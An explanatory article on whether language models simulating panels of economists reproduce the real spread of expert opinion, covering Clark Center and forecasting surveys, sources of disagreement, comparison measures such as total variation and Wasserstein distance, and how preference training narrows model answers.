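# Simulated Panels of Economists: Do Language Models Reproduce the Spread of Expert Opinion?

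## What polls of economists record

A simulated panel of economists is a set of answers from a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that a researcher treats as if each came from a different expert. To test such a panel, researchers usually ask the model questions that real economists have already answered in opinion polls or forecasting surveys, then compare the answers. Simulated panels appeal to researchers partly because professors are busy and a model will answer any number of questions. It is still unclear whether the simulated answers reproduce the spread of expert opinion, including the minority who disagree, or cluster around one confident answer. Judging this requires knowing what the human polls contain and where the disagreement in them comes from.

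### One question and 41 economists

The best-known opinion polls of economists come from the University of Chicago's Kent A. Clark Center, whose US panel used to go by the name of the IGM Economic Experts Panel. In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* poll, 41 economists at American universities faced a comparison between artificial intelligence and the internet. The statement was that ten years' use of AI would have a "substantially bigger impact" on growth in real income per head, during the two decades after that, than the internet had had during the previous two. It covered only the US and Western Europe. (Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley took a companion statement to be about 2033 to 2053, which dates the poll to 2023.)

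Three of the 41 panelists did not answer. The other 38 voted as follows. The last column weights each vote by the panelist's confidence in it, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Answer | Panelists | Share of votes | Share by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 8 | 21% | 20% |
| Uncertain | 25 | 66% | 69% |
| Disagree | 5 | 13% | 11% |

Kenneth Judd of Stanford agreed, with a confidence of 7. He wrote that AI "will economize on use of inputs" and so raise measured growth directly, whereas the internet's effect was harder to measure. Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth disagreed, with a confidence of 1, and asked why anyone should expect more from AI when "Internet plus smart phone did not move the needle". Thaler's vote therefore counts one-seventh as much as Judd's in the weighted tally.

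A panelist can be highly confident in the answer "uncertain". Caroline Hoxby of Stanford chose that answer with a confidence of 10, and explained on the companion statement that she was "confident that this is uncertain". She was sure that the available analysis could not settle the matter, which is different from having no idea. Weighting by confidence raises the share of "uncertain" answers here because of panelists like her.

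The format has stayed much the same since the panel began. *Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) dates its start to late September 2011, while *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) gives late 2010. Panelists choose among "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree" and "strongly disagree". They can also record "no opinion" or not answer, and they can add a comment. The organizers usually send panelists draft wording beforehand so that they can object to vague phrases. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, the US and European panels together have over 80 members, and since September 2022 the statements have used only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behavior in question, and "measurable" means the direction is clear even if experts might dispute the size.

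Two features make these polls useful to anyone building a simulation. Each question goes to the same panel, though its membership changes over time. Six of the 41 economists listed in the 2023 poll are missing from the 45 listed in a 2026 Clark Center poll, and ten are new. The Center also publishes every vote under the voter's name, so a researcher can compare a simulated Thaler's answers with Thaler's actual votes.

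The amount of disagreement varies widely from one statement to the next. In the Clark Center's *AI, Innovation and Society* poll, 31 European panelists agreed or strongly agreed that an effective ban on ChatGPT and similar services would measurably hurt a country's innovation. Seven were uncertain, and one, Karl Whelan of University College Dublin, disagreed. The Clark Center's *Cheap Groceries?* reports that more than 85 percent of the confidence-weighted vote agreed that tax-funded subsidies would pay for most of the discount at New York's city-owned grocery stores. Opinion was much less settled in the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), on whether AI will substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. In that poll, which Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) dates to May, almost two-thirds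 of the weighted vote went to "uncertain", 9 percent to "agree" and 25 percent to "disagree" or "strongly disagree". A faithful simulation would have to be nearly unanimous about groceries and mostly undecided about unemployment.

### Surveys that ask for numbers

Forecasting surveys record opinion as numerical forecasts. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. The European Central Bank (ECB) started its own SPF in 1999. Every quarter, forecasters at institutions such as banks, consultancies and research institutes submit point forecasts, or single numbers, for variables such as inflation, growth and unemployment. For some variables they also give density forecasts, in which they divide 100 percent among several ranges. A respondent might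 put 20 percent on inflation between 1.5 and 2 percent, 50 percent on the next range up, and the rest on other ranges. The Philadelphia Fed and the ECB publish the individual answers under ID numbers instead of names, so researchers can follow an anonymous forecaster for years.

Density forecasts distinguish a forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement among forecasters, while an "uncertain" vote can reflect either. A wide distribution means that the forecaster is unsure. If every distribution is narrow but their centers are far apart, the forecasters disagree and each is fairly sure. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, found that academics often disagreed in this second way. In 1996 they asked labor and public economists at 40 leading American universities for best estimates of economic quantities, with a 95 percent range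 around each. For most questions, a large proportion of the individual ranges did not contain the group's average best estimate. A simulation that copied each economist's stated uncertainty but ignored the differences between economists would therefore produce too narrow a spread of opinion.

The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, also collects numerical expectations. Duke began it in 1996, and the two Reserve Banks joined in 2020. Its respondents are finance chiefs, most of them not economists, who answer about their own firms' revenue, prices and hiring as well as the national economy. Researchers can eventually check the forecasts in all of these surveys against what happened. They usually cannot do this for a Clark Center statement about what a policy caused, because nobody observes what would have happened without the policy.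 For most of those statements, they can compare a simulation only with the vote.

### Why economists disagree

Gordon and Dahl studied 2,834 responses to the Chicago panel's first 80 questions. They started from the hypothesis that economists share one view of the evidence, including its gaps. They counted an answer as a dissent only if it took the side opposite the consensus. By this definition, 6 percent of responses were dissents, and 32 of the 80 questions had none. But a question can then count as consensus even when many panelists are uncertain. On whether the Fed's new policies of 2011 would add at least one percentage point to growth in 2012, 41 percent of the panel answered "uncertain" and 54 percent disagreed to some degree, which counts as consensus because nobody agreed. If any answer other than the most common one counts as a difference, the figure rises to 30 percent. Most of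 the disagreement on this panel is therefore between panelists who take a side and those who don't.

The size of the research literature mattered most. Questions with a large academic literature had 25 percentage points less uncertainty and 8 points less dissent than questions with none. The most divided vote was on whether natural gas from fracking would significantly stimulate US merchandise exports. Panelists split almost evenly among the three answers. The issue had no obvious partisan slant, and very little research had been published on it.

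Economists' policy views also vary with their values. Fuchs and colleagues asked their 134 respondents to rate 13 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favor). The median standard deviation was 28.5 among labor economists and 29.3 among public economists, close to the 28.9 that answers spread evenly over the scale would give. Three-quarters of respondents fell on the same side for only one proposal, a higher gasoline tax. Policy views correlated much more with answers about redistribution, equity and individual responsibility (median correlations of 0.53 for labor economists and 0.35 for public economists) than with estimates of economic quantities (0.18 and 0.13).

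The minimum wage is the starkest case. Respondents' values, which Fuchs and colleagues combined into one left-right score, accounted for 51 percent of the variation in support for raising it, while their estimates of how many teenagers would lose their jobs accounted for 2.5 percent. Estimates mattered more for school funding, where economists who expected state funding to raise test scores were clearly more likely to favor it. Values and estimates together still left over 60 percent of the variation in the average policy question unexplained in both fields. A model given an economist's politics and reading of the literature will therefore often mispredict the economist's position on a policy.

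These results partly contradict Gordon and Dahl's, but much of the gap comes from the questions. Fuchs and colleagues asked what governments should do, while the Chicago panel mostly votes on what effects policies would have. An earlier survey by Fuchs supports this reading. He asked 50 health economists both kinds of question and scored their disagreement from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). They scored 0.77 on policy and 0.52 on the causes of health and health spending. But Gordon and Dahl also looked separately at questions involving distribution or market failure, and could not detect a liberal and a conservative camp there either. The panel had only about 40 members, so such camps could exist without being detected.

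Panelists with the same field of expertise agreed with each other somewhat more than other pairs did, and specialists were less likely to answer "uncertain". A shared employer or a doctorate from the same university made no detectable difference to agreement, so a simulation that gave every Chicago-trained economist the free-market answer would create a split that Gordon and Dahl looked for and did not find. Panelists with Chicago doctorates did report more confidence than those with Berkeley doctorates, by about 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. Gordon and Dahl also found that some panelists were consistently more inclined than others to dissent or avoid taking a side, which chance alone could not explain.

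Answers also depend on how respondents read the question. Sapienza and Zingales compared the Chicago panel with a representative sample of Americans on 19 questions and found that agreement differed by 35 percentage points on average. They attributed part of the gap to economists reading the statements literally. Ninety-two percent of the panel agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, the figures were 46 and 43 percent, as if people took the two statements to mean roughly the same thing. Sapienza and Zingales suspected that panelists, who vote under their own names before their peers, treat a statement rather like an exam question and give the answer that the literature supports, which may differ from the advice they would give a minister. They did not test this hypothesis.

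The panelists' comments show how much their answers can depend on a question's wording. On the internet comparison, David Autor of MIT agreed that AI would have the bigger impact but wrote that he was uncertain whether it would produce faster growth. His colleague Daron Acemoglu also agreed, and commented that AI might slow growth in emerging economies. Neither comment fits easily with the vote. Whelan, the only panelist to dissent on the ChatGPT ban, argued that economists do not yet know what these tools will do for productivity, but another panelist might well have voted "uncertain" for the same reason. In a further Clark Center poll, on AI and the earnings of high-skilled workers, Aaron Edlin of Berkeley noted that the answer might depend on what "high skill" means. Fuchs and colleagues called such differences in reading "interpretation noise". They found it even in a question they had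 considered purely factual, about the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent, where some respondents may have counted pensions and others not.

### Whose opinions these are

The Chicago panel is small and very select. Its organizers, as quoted by the blog The Dangerous Economist (2011), said that about 40 opinions are enough if the sample represents the wider population. They also described the members as senior faculty at the most elite US research universities, mixed by party, region and age. These two statements are in tension if the wider population means all economists. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* reports an average age of 61 for an expert panel that uses the same answer options as the Chicago panel.

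Wider surveys give some idea of what a select panel might miss. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a Bet On It blog post replying to Gordon and Dahl, drew on a survey of economics professors in which 49.3 percent opposed a higher minimum wage and Democratic and Republican voters often gave quite different answers. FEE, a free-market advocacy organization, has publicized a survey by Doris Geide-Stevenson and Alvaro La Parra Perez of more than 1,400 members of the American Economic Association. These surveys don't make the Chicago votes wrong as a record of what the panelists think. But a simulation that failed to match those votes might, in principle, be closer to the profession at large, and nobody could tell from the Chicago votes alone.

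### How a language model answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. For example, if a model gives "agree" a probability of 70 percent, "uncertain" 25 percent and "disagree" 5 percent at a temperature of 1, these become roughly 88, 11 and 0.5 percent at 0.5, and 54, 32 and 14 percent at 2. Near 0, the model almost always answers "agree". Changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, but it never changes which answer is most likely, and it adds no new evidence or values of the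 kind that divide real economists.

The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict a vast amount of text. Developers then usually add preference training, which makes the model favor answers that human or automated raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known version. Raters reward a reply for being helpful or well argued, and nothing in that process ties the probability of "disagree" to the share of economists who disagree. A researcher can also shift the probabilities by adding a persona to the question. A persona describes the person the model is to answer as, such as a 60-year-old labor economist with a doctorate from MIT.

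A simulated panel can get the majority view right and still miss the disagreement. If a model answered "uncertain" to the internet comparison all 38 times, it would give the modal answer and match 25 of the 38 real votes, but it would represent none of the 13 economists who took a side. Across the 80 questions in Gordon and Dahl's data, a panel that always gave the modal answer would match about 70 percent of individual responses while showing no disagreement.

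## Measuring whether two panels match

Because counting matching votes rewards a panel that always gives the modal answer, researchers use several other measures, which often conflict. Suppose 40 economists vote on a statement, and a simulated panel of 40 votes on it too:

| Answer | Score | Economists | Simulated panel | Economists, cumulative | Simulated, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
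| Disagree | 2 | 8 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Uncertain | 3 | 10 | 4 | 50% | 10% |
| Agree | 4 | 15 | 36 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Strongly agree | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The cumulative columns give the share of each panel choosing that answer or one further towards "strongly disagree".

### Modal answers and means

Two panels have a modal match if the same answer is the most common in both. Here that answer is "agree", with 15 of the economists' votes and 36 of the simulated ones. The modal match would hold however the other 25 economists voted, as long as no other answer received 15 or more votes.

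Some researchers also count near matches, where the simulated answer is within one step of the economists' modal answer. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) used both rules to compare 15 language models with Clark Center polls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came seventh on exact matches, with 58.9 percent, but first on near matches, with 96.6 percent. The looser rule is very easy to satisfy, since a model that always answered "uncertain" would have a near match whenever the modal answer was "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree".

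A simulated panel can match the most common answer every time and still reproduce the distribution of answers poorly. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used data from an unpublished 2010 experiment in which people chose among three Korean brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. They built one crude predictor that assigned everyone the most popular brand for each promotion, and another that ignored the promotions and always predicted the overall brand shares. They compared both with the real choices using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they differ more. The first predictor matched the most popular brand every time but scored 0.216, almost three times the second predictor's 0.074.

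The difference in means uses every vote. If *p*ₖ is the share of economists who chose the answer with score *k*, their mean is Σ *k* *p*ₖ, or 3.33. The simulated mean is 3.90, a gap of less than 0.6 on a five-point scale. But panels with the same mean can differ widely in how much their members disagree. A panel of 20 economists who strongly agree and 20 who strongly disagree has a mean of 3, and so does a panel of 40 who are uncertain.

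### Distances between whole distributions

Total variation distance compares the two panels answer by answer. If *q*ₖ is the simulated share for answer *k*, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

and runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for panels with no answer in common. In the example the gaps are 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.525 and 0.125, which add up to 1.05, so the distance is 0.525. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, describe it as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers to make the distributions equal. Here that means 21 of the 40 economists.

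Total variation ignores how far they would have to move. If five economists went from "strongly agree" to "agree", the distance from their original votes would be 0.125, and it would still be 0.125 if they went to "strongly disagree". Wasserstein-1 distance counts the steps. With *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ as the cumulative shares up to answer *k*,

W₁ = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ|, for *k* = 1 to 4

which comes to 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.125 = 0.825. The same figure follows from counting people. To turn the real panel into the simulated one, five economists move down one step and 16 others move up a total of 28 steps, making 33 steps among 40 people. The difference in means subtracts the downward steps from the upward ones, which is why it is only 23/40, or 0.575. Some researchers divide W₁ by the number of steps on the scale, so a value of 0.21 in one paper can describe the same gap as 0.825 in another.

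*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is the special case of Wasserstein distance in which all different answers are equally far apart. Whether that is a fault depends on the question. For agree–disagree scales, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a measure should penalize a small error less than a reversal. But Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) argue in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* that Wasserstein distance needs a meaningful spacing between the options, which many multiple-choice questions lack. The Clark Center's options have a clear order but no agreed spacing, and "uncertain" is especially hard to place. Hoxby, who was fully confident that the answer was uncertain, was not obviously halfway between her colleagues who agreed and those who disagreed.

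The choice of measure can change whether two panels appear to match. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested models on 59 questions from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans' economic opinions. Models without preference training beat a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share, in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but only 11 on total variation. These models often had the shares wrong but put the misplaced votes near the right answers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a similar conflict in security surveys, where simulated experts looked close to human ones on Jensen–Shannon similarity (1 minus the divergence) but far off on a chi-square score. In the 40-person example, the two panels share only 47.5 percent of their votes, yet their Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0.71 if the logarithms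 are to base 2.

### Measures of spread

Distances measure how much two panels differ, but not whether the simulated panel's votes are too narrowly spread. The dispersion ratio measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated panel's votes by that of the economists' votes. The standard deviation, √(Σ *p*ₖ(*k* − mean)²), is 0.30 for the simulated panel and 1.08 for the economists, so the ratio is 0.28. The ratio is undefined when the economists are unanimous, because their standard deviation is then zero. Like the mean, it also assumes that the answer options are evenly spaced.

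The dissenter share is 25 percent for the economists (10 of 40) and zero for the simulated panel. The shares answering "uncertain", 25 and 10 percent, need a separate comparison. A researcher comparing the panels' views should count dissenters in both against the economists' majority. If the simulated panel leans the other way, counting dissenters against its own majority measures only its internal disagreement. A dissenter share does not distinguish mild from strong dissent.

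Expected pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen panelists give the same answer, about Σ *p*ₖ². It is 26 percent for the economists and 82 percent for the simulated panel. (The formula allows the same person to be drawn twice, and excluding that lowers the economists' figure to 24 percent.) The measure ignores the order of the answers, so a panel split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree" scores the same 50 percent as one split evenly between the two extremes.

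Individual matches can overstate how well a simulation reproduces a real panel. By the same arithmetic, a random simulated panelist agrees with a random economist with probability Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ, or 36 percent, while two real economists agree only 26 percent of the time.

Two more invented panels show how misleading any single measure can be. The first has eight people on each of the five answers. The second reverses the economists' distribution, with two people who strongly agree, eight who agree, ten who are uncertain, 15 who disagree and five who strongly disagree.

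| Measure, against the 40 economists | Simulated panel | Eight on each answer | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal match | Yes | No | No |
| Difference in means | +0.575 | −0.325 | −0.65 |
| Total variation | 0.525 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.825 | 0.475 | 0.65 |
| Dispersion ratio | 0.28 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Dissenters (economists have 25%) | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise agreement (economists have 26%) | 82% | 20% | 26% |

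The mirror image has the same dispersion and pairwise agreement as the economists, but its majority is on the wrong side. On both distances it is still closer to the economists than the simulated panel is, even though the simulated panel has the majority right. The even split, which contains no information about the question, is the closest on both. A researcher who reports a distance should therefore also report a measure of direction, a measure of spread, and the score of an uninformed guess.

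Criteria for a match also conflict in real simulations. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated the answers of 85 people to two psychological scales in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings and the prompts. Simulations that did well on one criterion, such as ranking the respondents correctly, often did badly on another.

### The noise floor

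Another 40 economists with similar views would not have voted in exactly the same proportions. If the panelists are a random sample, the standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When 25 percent of 40 respondents dissent, the standard error is 6.8 percentage points and the 95 percent interval runs from about 12 to 38 percent. With 15 respondents the standard error would be 11 points, and with 350 it would be just over 2. The most common answer could also change. If the 40 economists' shares were the true ones, "uncertain" would tie with or overtake "agree" in nearly one in five new panels.

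The Clark Center, however, polls a fixed roster of invited professors, not a random sample. If the aim is only to reproduce what these professors said, their 25 percent dissent has no sampling error. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) takes the same approach to a fixed dataset of invented people. It does not test whether the distance between that dataset and a reference population is statistically significant, and it uses survey margins of error only to judge whether the distance is large.

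Most claims about simulated economists concern what experts in general think, so the panel stands in for other senior economists whom the organizers might have invited. Turnover in its membership shows that the list could easily have been different. Treating the panel as a sample is therefore a reasonable approximation, though a standard error does not account for any bias in whom the organizers chose.

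Resampling turns this idea into a benchmark for any measure. The researcher draws 40 names from the roster with replacement, recalculates the vote shares and measures their distance from the original shares. The average distance over a few thousand repetitions is the noise floor, the difference to expect from chance alone. In the example, it is about 0.12 for total variation and 0.19 for Wasserstein-1. If a perfect simulator also supplied only 40 random answers, the floors would rise to about 0.17 and 0.26. The simulated panel's distances of 0.525 and 0.825 are far above both sets of floors. A simulation that consistently scored well below the floor would also be suspicious, since the model might have seen the votes in training.

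When the comparison covers many questions, the researcher should draw panelists with all their votes. Gordon and Dahl found that some economists dissent more than others across questions, so drawing each vote separately would understate the noise in the average dissenter share.

Cummins randomly split the 85 respondents into halves 2,000 times. On one scale, with its range set to 1, the Wasserstein distance between halves was 0.05, and 95 percent of splits fell between 0.02 and 0.09. The simulated versions' distance from the humans averaged 0.19, with a central range of 0.04 to 0.36, so some were as close to the humans as the humans were to each other. Splitting a 40-person panel leaves only 20 members in each half, and unless the benchmark is corrected for this, it makes a simulation look better than it is. In the example, the difference in dissenter share would have a standard deviation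 of 14 points between two random halves, compared with 10 between two new panels of 40.

A second human study is a better benchmark, when one exists. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) uses nine business experiments that different research teams had repeated at different sites, and compares the models' distances from the human results with the distances between sites. Clark Center polls provide few such repeats. In Gürdal and Torul's data, the US and European panels voted at the same time on only one of 885 questions, and the two panels represent different groups of economists.

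Hong and colleagues propose a permutation test instead. The researcher mixes all 80 votes, deals them at random into two groups of 40 and recalculates the gap. The *p*-value is the proportion of deals that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In the example, all ten dissenters would land in the economists' group about once in 1,900 deals. But failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence of a match. If four simulated panelists had dissented, the simulation would have produced fewer than half the real number of dissenters, but a standard test at the 5 percent level would not have detected the shortfall. Researchers can detect errors of this size only by comparing the panels on many questions.

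### Pooling and abstentions

Pooling votes across many questions can hide differences between the panels on each one. Suppose the economists vote on 40 statements and divide each time as in the example, while the simulated panel is always unanimous. It strongly agrees with five statements, agrees with 15, is uncertain about ten, disagrees with eight and strongly disagrees with two. Over all 40 statements, the two panels' vote shares are identical, so total variation is 0, the dispersion ratio is 1 and a quarter of the simulated votes are on the disagreeing side. But when total variation is calculated separately for each statement, it averages 0.74, because the simulated panelists never disagree with one another.

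The remedy is to calculate each measure for each question and then average the results, as Grief-Albert and colleagues do with both distances. Averaging the dispersion ratio can hide errors, since a ratio of 0.5 on contested questions and 1.5 on settled ones averages to 1, though the spread is wrong everywhere. Pooled shares are still useful as a baseline for the simulation. When Moon and colleagues predicted how many packets of noodles people would buy under different promotions, using the pooled human distribution as the prediction for every promotion gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.64. The best model, which was told the promotion, did worse, at 1.47.

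Abstentions can distort the percentages used to calculate the distance between two panels. According to the Clark Center Forum's *Methodology*, its unweighted graphs include panelists who did not answer in the denominator, while its confidence-weighted graphs exclude them. In the poll comparing AI with the internet, the 25 "uncertain" votes are 66 percent of the 38 votes cast but 61 percent of the 41 panelists.

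The difference is big enough to reverse a finding. Gürdal and Torul tabulate human responses with about 18 percent under "no opinion" or abstention, while their models had to choose one of the five substantive answers. In that table GPT-5.2 looks slightly more inclined to disagree than the economists, with 16.0 percent of its answers on the two disagreeing options against their 14.7 percent. Once the abstentions are removed, the economists' figure rises to 17.9 percent, and GPT-5.2 is the less inclined to disagree. (Their modal matches already exclude abstentions, so this affects only the table of response shares.)

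A researcher can drop abstentions from both panels or offer both "no opinion" as a sixth answer. Dropping them changes what the test measures, because when panelists skip questions outside their field, the remaining group is more specialized. Unusable replies from a model cause a similar problem. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, between 13 and 21 percent of free-text replies from models without preference training matched none of the answer options. These failures are not equivalent to an economist's abstention, and removing them is harmless only if the remaining replies are representative.

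### Numerical forecasts

For point forecasts, the standard deviation and the dispersion ratio work as before, now in units such as percentage points of inflation. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is a common alternative because extreme answers barely affect it. This is a disadvantage when looking for dissenters, because a simulation could match the interquartile range while omitting every unusual forecast. For example, nine inflation forecasts of 1.4, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6 percent have an interquartile range of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.33. If the highest forecast rises to 4.0 percent, the standard deviation more than doubles to 0.69, while the interquartile range does not change.

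To calculate the Wasserstein distance between two equally large sets of numbers, a researcher sorts both sets, pairs the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and averages the gaps. The result reflects differences in both center and spread, but subtracting each set's mean beforehand removes the difference in center. Zhang and colleagues compared human and model decisions in an experiment about how much stock to order. The human orders covered a wide range, while those from GPT-4 and three other large models clustered on a few values, which suggested that the distances came mainly from too little spread in the models' orders.

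Researchers can also use Wasserstein distance to compare two density forecasts. Suppose a forecaster puts 20 percent on inflation between 1.5 and 2 percent, 50 percent on 2 to 2.5 and 30 percent on 2.5 to 3, and a simulated forecaster puts 100 percent on the middle range. Their cumulative probabilities differ by 0.2 at 2 percent inflation and by 0.3 at 2.5 percent. Adding these gaps and multiplying by the half-point width of the ranges gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 percentage points. When a survey's lowest and highest ranges are open-ended, the researcher has to assume where they stop.

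Averaging all the respondents' densities into one merges disagreement with individual uncertainty. The variance of the averaged density is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If three forecasters expect inflation of 1, 2 and 3 percent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, their averaged density has a variance of 0.09 + 0.67 = 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Three forecasters who all expect 2 percent, each with a standard deviation of 0.87, produce an averaged density with the same mean and standard deviation. To tell such panels apart, a researcher has to compare the spread of the individual means and the typical width of the individual densities separately. Neither comparison tests calibration, meaning whether events that forecasters call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

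## Asking one model many times, or many models once

The simplest way to fill a simulated panel is to ask one model the same question 40 times and count each reply as a vote, which requires no personas or economists' voting records. Another way is to ask several models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, once each. In both versions, the differences between panelists have to come from the models themselves, either from randomness in one model's replies or from differences in how developers trained several models.

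### The first repeated polls

Early researchers repeated questions to measure the model itself, not to simulate a crowd. Motoki et al. (2023) collected 100 answers from ChatGPT to each question in a set of political questionnaires, then resampled those answers 1,000 times to estimate how precisely they measured its position. They treated the answers as repeat measurements of a single model and concluded that it leaned left.

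Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, brought the method to economics. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT questions from several surveys of economists' opinions. Running on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT was a "one-handed economist with strong opinions", an allusion to President Truman's supposed wish for an adviser who could not say "on the other hand". With GPT-4o, it came much closer to an average economist, although it was more likely than real economists to endorse unorthodox views about the profession.

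Both models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't show whether models reproduce the spread of opinion, because a model can move from extreme positions to typical ones without its answers becoming more varied.

### Forty answers from one source

Suppose a model gives "disagree" a probability of 5 percent on some statement. A panel of 40 replies will contain two dissenters on average, and about one such panel in eight will contain none. With 4,000 replies, the share of dissenters will be very close to 5 percent, whether 3 percent or 30 percent of economists disagree. More replies give a better estimate of the model's own probabilities but no further information about economists.

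Those probabilities could still resemble the profession's vote shares. A model trained only to predict text should favor each continuation roughly as often as it occurs in similar text, so if a fifth of what economists write on a subject takes the minority side, the model's probabilities should partly reflect that. But some economists write much more than others, so shares of text don't match shares of economists. One prolific advocate can produce more text on fracking and exports than 30 colleagues who have never studied the subject, and those 30 are the most likely to vote "uncertain". The model's probability for an answer also depends on its uncertainty about what the question means and which words should come next, and neither kind of uncertainty is disagreement among economists.

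Even if repeated replies from one model matched a panel's vote shares on every question, they would not reproduce the links between each panelist's answers. Each reply is a fresh draw, so the seventh reply about the minimum wage has no connection with the seventh reply about tariffs. Real panelists carry their values and habits, including a readiness to dissent, from one poll to the next. A researcher checking whether opponents of one policy also oppose another would find no relationship in the model's replies.

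An experiment in *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) lets us estimate how much the replies vary in practice. Chupilkin asked GPT-4o mini to act as a minister or central bank governor and rate a policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). There were five policies, including a fiscal stimulus and a trade liberalization. Each came with high or low forecasts for seven outcomes, including growth, inflation, unemployment and inequality, which makes 5 × 2⁷ = 640 scenarios. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times at a temperature of 1.

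The average rating for a scenario ranged from 99.3 when all the forecasts were favorable to 25.9 when none were. Ratings varied much less within a scenario. A simple regression on the seven forecasts and the type of policy explained 82 percent of the variance in all 64,000 ratings, which had a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The unexplained part therefore had a standard deviation of 17.3 × √(1 − 0.824), or about 7 points. Repeated ratings of the same scenario cannot have varied by more than that on average, and probably varied by less, because the unexplained part also includes any interactions between the forecasts.

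The economists whom Fuchs and colleagues surveyed rated real policy proposals on the same 0 to 100 scale, and their ratings of a typical proposal had a standard deviation of about 29 points. The comparison is rough because those economists had to judge each proposal's effects for themselves, while Chupilkin's prompt supplied the effects. Economists given the same forecasts would presumably have disagreed less. But their disagreement came more from values than from estimates of economic quantities, so it would be surprising if sharing forecasts removed three-quarters of the spread.

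Other work with older models has found similar results. VoxEU's *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT made budget decisions about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its choices scored higher on rationality than human subjects' choices, and the preferences behind them varied less. Changing the amount of randomness made little difference to the scores.

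### How preference training narrows the answers

Preference training is the most common explanation for this lack of variety, and the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how it could arise. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability of reply *y* before training and *r*(*y*) the reward that the raters' judgments imply. Training pushes the model towards

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

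where *β* controls how strongly the developer penalizes departures from the original model. A small *β* lets the rewards dominate.

Suppose a model is equally likely to agree or disagree with a statement, and 60 percent of raters prefer the reply that agrees. The usual way of turning comparisons into rewards gives that reply an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If *β* is 1, the trained model will agree 60 percent of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of agreeing become exp(4.1) to 1, and the model will agree about 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of the raters preferred the reply that disagrees.

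Actual training usually stops short of this optimum, and raters judge whole replies, mostly on subjects that Clark Center polls have not covered. The raters may never have compared two positions on the minimum wage. They may have just preferred replies that sounded measured, which would favor "agree" over "strongly agree" on almost any topic.

Santurkar and colleagues gave an early account of the narrowing in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) cites that paper for the finding that models trained to follow instructions collapse towards the most common opinion. Later evidence comparing models with and without such training is fairly indirect. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compared the policy recommendations of chat models with those of base models, which have only learned to predict text. GPT-4o mini graded each recommendation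 as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Both groups leaned left, though the base models generally leaned less. Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, two models trained further towards explicit political positions, mostly produced recommendations that matched those positions. Training after the prediction stage can therefore move a model's position a long way, but the base models' milder lean doesn't show that their opinions are more varied.

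Zarifhonarvar (2025) examined spread in simulated surveys about inflation. Proprietary models generally showed less disagreement than open-source ones. More preference training by commercial developers could explain this, but the two kinds of model also differ in size, training data and much else, and most open-source chat models have had preference training too.

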